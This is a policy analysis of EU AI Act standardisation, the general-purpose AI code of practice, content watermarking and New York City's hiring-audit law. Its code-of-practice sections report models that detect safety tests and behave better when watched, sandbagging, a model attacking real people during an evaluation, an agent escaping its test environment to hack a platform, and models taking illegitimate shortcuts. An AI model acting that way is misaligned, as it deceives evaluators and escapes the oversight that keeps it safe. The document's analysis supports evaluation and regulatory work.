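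The April 2025 deadline was unrealistic. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so the drafters had nine months with the final law. EN 18286, one of the easier standards, took about 22 months from project approval to publication. The drafters knew the main requirements earlier from the Commission's proposal, but details of the law changed while they were writing. They then learned from the February 2025 review, with two months left, how far their drafts were from what the Commission wanted.

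The committee's size probably slowed the work. adamleonsmith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and its members have to reach a consensus. CEN and CENELEC in effect accepted this explanation when they gave six drafts to a small group. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity reached the enquiry seven months later. This suggests but doesn't prove that the small group sped them up, because CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts in their announcement. Dropping the final vote cannot have helped the drafts reach the enquiry, since the vote comes afterward.

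JTC 21 also chose to develop the risk and trustworthiness standards itself rather than jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of what ETUC calls the specificities of the European context. A joint text might have been faster, but the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it might not have met the Act's requirements.

An older case from EU product law shows that standards can be very late even when measurement is easy. The revision of EN 197-1, the European cement standard, has been under way for more than a decade, according to adamleonsmith. Laboratories can measure the strength of cement by crushing a hardened sample, so the delay must have other causes. AI standards would probably have been late even if robustness were as easy to measure as cement strength.

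Radio equipment is a closer comparison. EU law required makers of many connected devices to protect them against cyberattacks, but some of these duties had no harmonised standard until EN 18031 in 2025. Nearly all manufacturers therefore had to plan for an expensive examination by a notified body. The EU also postponed those duties by a year, to August 2025. Once the standard had legal force, manufacturers could assess their own products. If the AI standard is late, makers of biometric systems would have to plan for a similar examination by a notified body.

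### How the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed linking the start to the availability of adequate tools for companies, such as standards, common specifications or official guidance. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the duties for listed uses would begin six months after the Commission decided these tools existed, and the duties for AI in products twelve months after. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would begin at the end of 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in products.

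If the Commission had declared the tools adequate on 1 March 2027, for example, the duties on recruitment software would have started on 1 September 2027. If it had declared nothing, they would have started in December 2027, even without a robustness standard. Tying the start date to the declaration could therefore bring the duties forward, but could not delay them until a measurement method was ready. The Commission could also have made the declaration based on guidance alone, without a measurement method.

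Parliament and the governments removed the link and kept the later dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Fixed dates address the complaint in CADE's article that companies would face a shifting deadline. But they also prevent the duties on recruitment software from starting before December 2027, even if good standards appear early. To avoid further delays, Parliament and the governments want the Commission to ensure that measures to help companies comply are in place on time.

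Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The final regulation is dated 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied.

In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board raised concerns about postponing the main high-risk duties while AI was developing so quickly. In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council reply in substance that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. They add that the amendments are not meant to reduce protection.

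That assurance is hard to accept in full, because the Act largely exempts older systems. If a company puts a system on the market before the start date, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The company may keep selling new copies of an unchanged system after that date. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, though the original timetable would have required it to comply from launch. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to launch such exempt systems. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

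There is still a reasonable case for the postponement. Many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the law, and companies would have had no cited standard if the duties had started in August 2026. But postponing the duties doesn't produce a measurement method. In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans for common specifications, although it said it could fill gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. If the robustness standard is late again, the most likely substitute is guidance, which gives no presumption of conformity.

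### Who should decide what is acceptable

The delay has drawn attention to the people who write the standards. Toy and machinery standards mostly concern physical safety, but the AI standards also concern rights such as non-discrimination. In *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about rights. In a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that fundamental rights might pose a new challenge for standards, and wrote that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce.

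The risk-management draft has an annex on setting criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights, but it leaves each provider to decide what level is acceptable for its own product. Critics worry that a private committee will decide how much discrimination is tolerable, but under this draft companies would make that decision instead.

Accounts of JTC 21's membership also differ. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory in which 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Together these two groups made up 55% of the members, while civil society made up 9%. The European Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

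Both figures could be right. The questionnaire covered the working groups that do the drafting, and it may have classified consultants differently. If the 24 consultants were counted as independents, the companies' share of the 143 members would fall from 55% to 38%. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference, because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform and the membership list there does not show employers. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who the others are or whom they represent.

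In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. Its complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

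The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the judgments therefore do not apply to minutes and working papers. It also argued against adopting the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. It does fund some groups that can counterbalance these companies, giving the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work. A group representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality and risk management.

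The Commission has a point about expertise, since someone has to know how AI systems fail. But knowing how often a system fails doesn't settle how many failures the public should accept, and people affected by the system have as good a claim to take part in that decision as its manufacturer. They cannot easily take part if they first learn about the arguments when a draft reaches the enquiry, especially now that the committee may leave their comments for the next version.

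In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that the court had left open whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She publicised these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

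Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules. Legislators could make such openness compulsory through an October 2026 proposal to reform European standard-setting.

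## The EU codes of practice for general-purpose models and labelled content

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 without any harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Independent experts instead wrote a voluntary code of practice. A second code covers the marking of AI-generated images, sound, video and text.

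### Article 55 and the compute threshold

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The evaluation requirement depends on standardised protocols, but no harmonised standard contains any.

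A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed scale for capability, so legislators added a proxy. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition).

Engineers can estimate this number before training starts. For common designs, a good approximation is

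C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10^25 and crosses it, although users might not notice any difference.

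Compute therefore has a definition, a method and a threshold, which is more than the Act offers for robustness, but its link to capability is in doubt. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10^25 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years and escape the presumption. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and obtain much of its ability with little computing. Many models also solve harder problems when they get more computing time for each answer, which the training figure does not include.

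The compute proxy can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will exceed a fixed threshold, even though the Act's definition refers to the most advanced ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold captured every frontier model at the time and might change. That was good evidence that the threshold missed nothing important in July 2025, but it is little evidence about later models.

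These errors are tolerable because the threshold determines only which providers must evaluate their models, not whether those models are safe. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission may designate a capable model that falls below it.

### The legal weight of the code

The code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies subject to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

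OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55, but it has to show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, as the Parliament's research service points out, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable compliance tool. The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes the caveat that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find a company in breach of Article 55 even if the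 company had carried out every step in the code.

### From the framework to the tests

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a provider first writes its own framework for finding, judging and reducing systemic risks. The framework must explain which risks the provider would accept, what protection it would add as its models became more capable, and when it expects a model to reach the next level of risk. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, and review the framework at least once a year after a model's release.

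The provider then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. An inspector can easily see whether the file covers the four compulsory risks, but must use judgement to decide whether the company should have added a fifth.

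The next step is evaluation, where the chapter is most like a scientific protocol. Tests must have internal validity, meaning the results are accurate within the test, for instance because the sample is large enough and the answers were not in the training data. They must also have external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. Testers should try to bring out everything the model can do, and be at least as skilled as the criminals in the scenario. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and the provider must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

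All of this must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at the time. The requirement therefore rises automatically as methods improve. But the baseline depends on what a few companies accept, and even the forefront of a young science may not be good enough to answer the question.

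The provider must combine the evidence to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate". One company could write "moderate" and another "critical" after studying the same evidence, and no calculation would show which was right.

### Tiers, acceptance and outside checks

The provider sets risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider chooses where each tier begins, but it must describe the tiers in its framework before applying them, much as Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to set their thresholds before a test.

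Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example of such tiers. A model at level CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Tests can measure how many laboratory questions a model answers correctly, but deciding from that score whether it could replace a rare expert requires a judgement about what experts contribute.

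The provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with an "appropriate" safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for protective measures that fail. Otherwise it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add protection and repeat the assessment. The provider must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision in detail and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The list helps an inspector tell when the provider has to reconsider, for example when the provider wrote that its decision depends on a filter blocking questions about pathogens and someone has since defeated the filter.

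Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To meet that second exception, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The reference model can be any model already on sale when the chapter came out, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A comparison with an older model can therefore replace outside testing, even if nobody ever measured how safe the older model was.

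After release, the provider must monitor the model and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines are the most precise numbers in the chapter, but the provider still has to judge whether its model led to the harm.

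The table separates the two kinds of requirement.

| Step | What an inspector can count or date | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Delivery and yearly review | Whether it is state of the art |
| Risk identification | Coverage of the four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| Evaluation | Scores, sample sizes, repeated runs | Whether the test resembles real use |
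| Risk estimate | Whether the report contains one | Probability and severity |
| Tiers | Whether the model meets a tier's criteria | Where each tier begins |
| Acceptance | Whether a written justification exists | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Outside evaluators | Whether they tested the model | Whether their skills were adequate |
| Incident reports | Days until the first report | Whether the model led to the harm |

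The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published in October 2026, covers the part of the chapter on responsibilities inside a company and includes a detailed checklist. An inspector can establish from documents whether a company has a risk committee and a chief risk officer, but has no comparable way to establish that a 2% chance of a serious cyberattack is acceptable.

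### When a model recognises the test

External validity is the weakest point in this chain, because the newest models often detect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model follows the goals its developers intend. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

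This resembles drivers who brake for a speed camera. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the testers will observe a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary use, the rate there will be

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%.

The test would then have been carried out correctly and still have underestimated the problem by a factor of ten.

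The testers could try to correct for this by counting only the trials in which the model expressed no suspicion of being tested. But in 1,000 trials there would be only about 40 of these, with perhaps eight violations. The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The 40 trials would not be a random sample either, because the scenarios that look least like a test may also be the least likely to prompt a violation. And a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in the reasoning text that testers read.

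The 96% figure does not show how much Mythos 5.2 changes its behaviour when it suspects a test. A model could always suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, in which case its results would be good evidence. There is little public evidence on the difference in behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in its own behavioural audits and found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimated the size or direction of the effect.

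A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of trials, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of trials without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the method directly measures how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told about the benchmark, and it would work on a larger scale.

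A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During a British cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that others rely on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A provider might excuse a bad test result by saying the model assumed that nobody real was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept that excuse, because the model can make the same assumption when it is false.

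The problem affects tests of ability and tests of conduct differently. Further training on similar tasks may reveal an ability that a model hides, and the code requires providers to use such techniques. It is harder to find out how a model would behave if it did not detect that it was being observed. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and separately examined whether the models could distinguish evaluation from real use. This approach at least quantifies the weakness of the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that the weakness may become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing that they recognise a test.

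Samwald and colleagues anticipated that a model might detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform. They count this as deception and require techniques that minimise the risk. But a provider may demonstrate external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A provider could describe those differences accurately, satisfy that provision, and still not know how its model behaves in use.

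Monitoring models after release would help, since it does not depend on a staged test. A common method uses one AI model to read another's actions and reasoning and block harmful steps. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a company's tests and monitoring both become less reliable, it has weaker evidence for its own statement that a risk is acceptable.

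### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the duties during their first year. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

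The first occasion to use these powers came quickly. In the summer an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Two days before enforcement began, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September a spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

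In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first test of the rules' limits. The Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The code is clearer on that point, because its signatories agree to assess risks during development as well as after release.

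According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Most of these questions have factual answers. A company can count incidents, list the affected countries and show which rules it changed. The question about monitoring is harder, because no law or code specifies how easy a model must be to monitor. If a company replied that its monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, down from 90% a year earlier, the AI Office would have evidence of a decline. To find a breach, it would still have to argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable or that the company's methods had fallen behind the state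 of the art.

### Self-declaration and speed

The main criticism of the code is that regulators rely on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside the companies. Banking supervisors have faced a similar problem with banks that use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need.

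Martino Lena argues that the difficulty starts earlier, because even a regulator with full access would be checking companies against their own definitions of "safe", of a conclusive evaluation and of when testing may stop. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing how to make them. Outsiders could then compare a company that stopped testing after 20 days without a serious finding with one that stopped after 60, and ask for reasons. This would not establish which period was long enough, but it would make an unusually low standard harder to hide.

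The best argument for the code is its speed. Its chairs and vice-chairs say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they finished the safety chapter about nine months after their appointment. CEN and CENELEC took almost 41 months from the Commission's request to the first cited standard for high-risk systems. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the code's drafters did not need the approval of national standards bodies and could leave the hardest choices to providers. But the slower procedure has not yet produced a better answer on the acceptable level of risk, since the draft standard on risk management also leaves that to each company.

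The ability to revise a code quickly is also valuable. When the chapter appeared in July 2025, the evidence on models that recognise tests was much weaker than it is now. A revised code could require each provider to run its main tests with and without signs that the situation is artificial, and to report the difference. Researchers can already do this, as peralice's experiment shows on a small scale. A standard with the same requirement would first have to go through an enquiry and perhaps a vote.

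Because the code is voluntary, companies can decline to sign a stricter version, as Meta declined to sign this one. Any revision would therefore have to take into account what companies will accept, which makes new reporting requirements a more likely improvement than a common limit on risk.

### Marks on AI-generated content

Compliance with the duty to mark AI-generated content is easier to measure. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect its origin. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Unlike the similar phrase in Article 9, this one is accompanied by explicit references to cost and the limits of each type of content.

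The two common kinds of mark are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as a signed record of the program that made an image. It is easy to read, but it disappears if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, for example in the brightness of the pixels, and can survive a screenshot. The first draft of the EU's labelling code, from December 2025, combined the two on the grounds that no single technique is enough. Under the draft, providers would also offer a free way to detect their marks. By August 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed the finished code, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

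How robust a watermark is depends on the edit it has to withstand and on how many false alarms are acceptable. A simplified watermark for text illustrates both. A secret key divides all words into two halves, "green" and "red", and the system slightly favours green words. In a text of n words by a human, about half will be green by chance. The detector counts the green words, g, and calculates how far the count is from chance:

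z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2).

Suppose an AI text of 200 words contains 130 green ones. Then z is about 4.2, a value that about one human text in 90,000 would reach by chance. If an editor rewrites half the words, the remaining 100 contain about 65 green words and the new 100 about 50. The total falls to 115 and z to 2.1. The provider has to choose the value of z at which the detector flags a text.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per million human texts | Original AI text | Half-rewritten AI text |
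|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2 | About 23,000 | Detected | Barely detected |
| z = 4 | About 30 | Detected | Missed |

The lower threshold makes the mark more robust but less reliable, because it would wrongly label the writing of thousands of people as artificial. Article 50(2) requires both qualities and does not specify how to balance them. Short texts are even harder to mark reliably. A 50-word text with the same share of green words has a z of only 2.1, even if it is unedited. A provider could reasonably argue that a reliable mark on a two-sentence answer is not technically feasible.

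Tests in 2025 showed that marks can fail with or without a deliberate attack. In October, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with origin metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told its users that the video was artificial. The weakness was more in the distribution chain than in the mark, since a provider cannot make a platform preserve metadata or show it to users. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo built a tool called UnMarker that removes watermarks from images without access to the detector. Against the watermarks that researchers had considered the most robust, it reduced the best detection rate to 43%. UnMarker attacks the watermark deliberately, so this result does not show how often a mark survives ordinary edits such as cropping or compression.

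The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026. To check compliance, an authority can start by generating 1,000 images, running the provider's detector and counting the marks it finds, then cropping, compressing and screenshotting the images and counting again. It can also run the detector on 1,000 photographs to estimate the rate of false alarms. Two authorities that used the same edits would get similar results, which nobody can yet promise for a test of systemic risk. Authorities mainly lack decisions on which edits a mark must survive, how often it must survive them, and how many photographs the detector may wrongly flag.

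## Anti-discrimination rules for algorithms in New York City and Colorado

New York City and Colorado both passed laws against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to publish a specific statistic about their software. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024 instead required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI and let them decide how to measure it. The Colorado legislature replaced that law in 2026, before the state had enforced it.

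### The bias audit and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit and candidates receive notice, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The auditor must be independent, the audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after two delays.

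The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of candidates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose software for sorting job applications selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats this calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

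US employment law has a rule of thumb for such figures, the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may put a group at an unlawful disadvantage and justifies a closer look, though it doesn't prove discrimination. The software in the example falls below 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city law allows an employer whose software scores 0.75, or even 0.2, to publish the figure and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

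New York City defined a quantity and a formula for calculating it, but set no threshold. The formula is precise enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their audit firm, Eticas, turned the law's tests into a software tool.

### What the ratio misses

The impact ratio does not measure how well the software finds suitable employees. Software that chose candidates at random would select every group at about the same rate, so its ratios would all be close to 1.

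The audit under Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it can miss discrimination based on age or disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case about software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could have perfect ratios in the audit, and so could a tool that scores recorded interviews and marks down people with a stammer.

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women score above it, the ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% could still interview almost only men, if men got nearly all of the highest scores.

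The ratio between two groups' selection rates is unreliable when one group is small. Suppose the software selects 40% of a large group and would, in the long run, also select 40% of a smaller one. If only 20 members of the smaller group apply, chance alone will push the ratio of their selection rate to the large group's below 0.8 in about a quarter of audits. If 500 apply, that will happen in about one audit in 10,000.

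To avoid unreliable ratios from small samples, New York City's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a percentage is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. An audit of 100,000 applicants may omit a group of 1,900, which is enough for a reliable ratio, while an audit of 400 must include a group of 20. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, found that published audits left out 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

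Employers that contribute their own data may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same software. If the software selects 40% of men and 20% of women at one firm, and the reverse at another firm with the same number of applicants, the pooled ratio is 1, even though the ratio for the disadvantaged sex at each firm is 0.5.

Auditors have considerable freedom in applying the formula. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if it discloses the exclusion. Two auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same software without either making a mistake.

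### The search for published audits

*Null Compliance* provides the best early evidence of what employers did. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers to correct errors.

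| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may send them directly to applicants and the students did not apply for any jobs. The share with audits may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they knew from a pilot search for published audits.

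Some of the employers may not have used such software, and others may have used it but decided that the law did not apply to them. The figures therefore don't show that 95% of employers broke the law.

That decision depends on whether the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and work experience 30% each, needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, it no longer needs one unless the score overrules the other factors, even though the software is the same and may be just as biased.

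Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody can tell from a missing audit whether an employer has broken the law. They propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

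Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, since auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had removed an audit with low ratios from its website, though the researchers could not find out why.

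Employers have an incentive to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the people suing. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not penalise a low one, but publishing it could expose the employer to penalties under other laws.

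### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

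*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints about hiring software. This is weak evidence that employers were complying, because the hotline was faulty and rejected applicants usually don't know whether software was involved or how much weight it had.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

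The difference between one and 17 shows that a fixed formula does not by itself make inspections repeatable. Two inspectors can agree that 0.30 divided by 0.40 is 0.75 but disagree about whether the auditor was independent or the data suitable. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so better procedures could narrow the gap. But even a perfect review of these 32 companies would have missed employers that failed to publish a required audit.

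The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* describes the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement.

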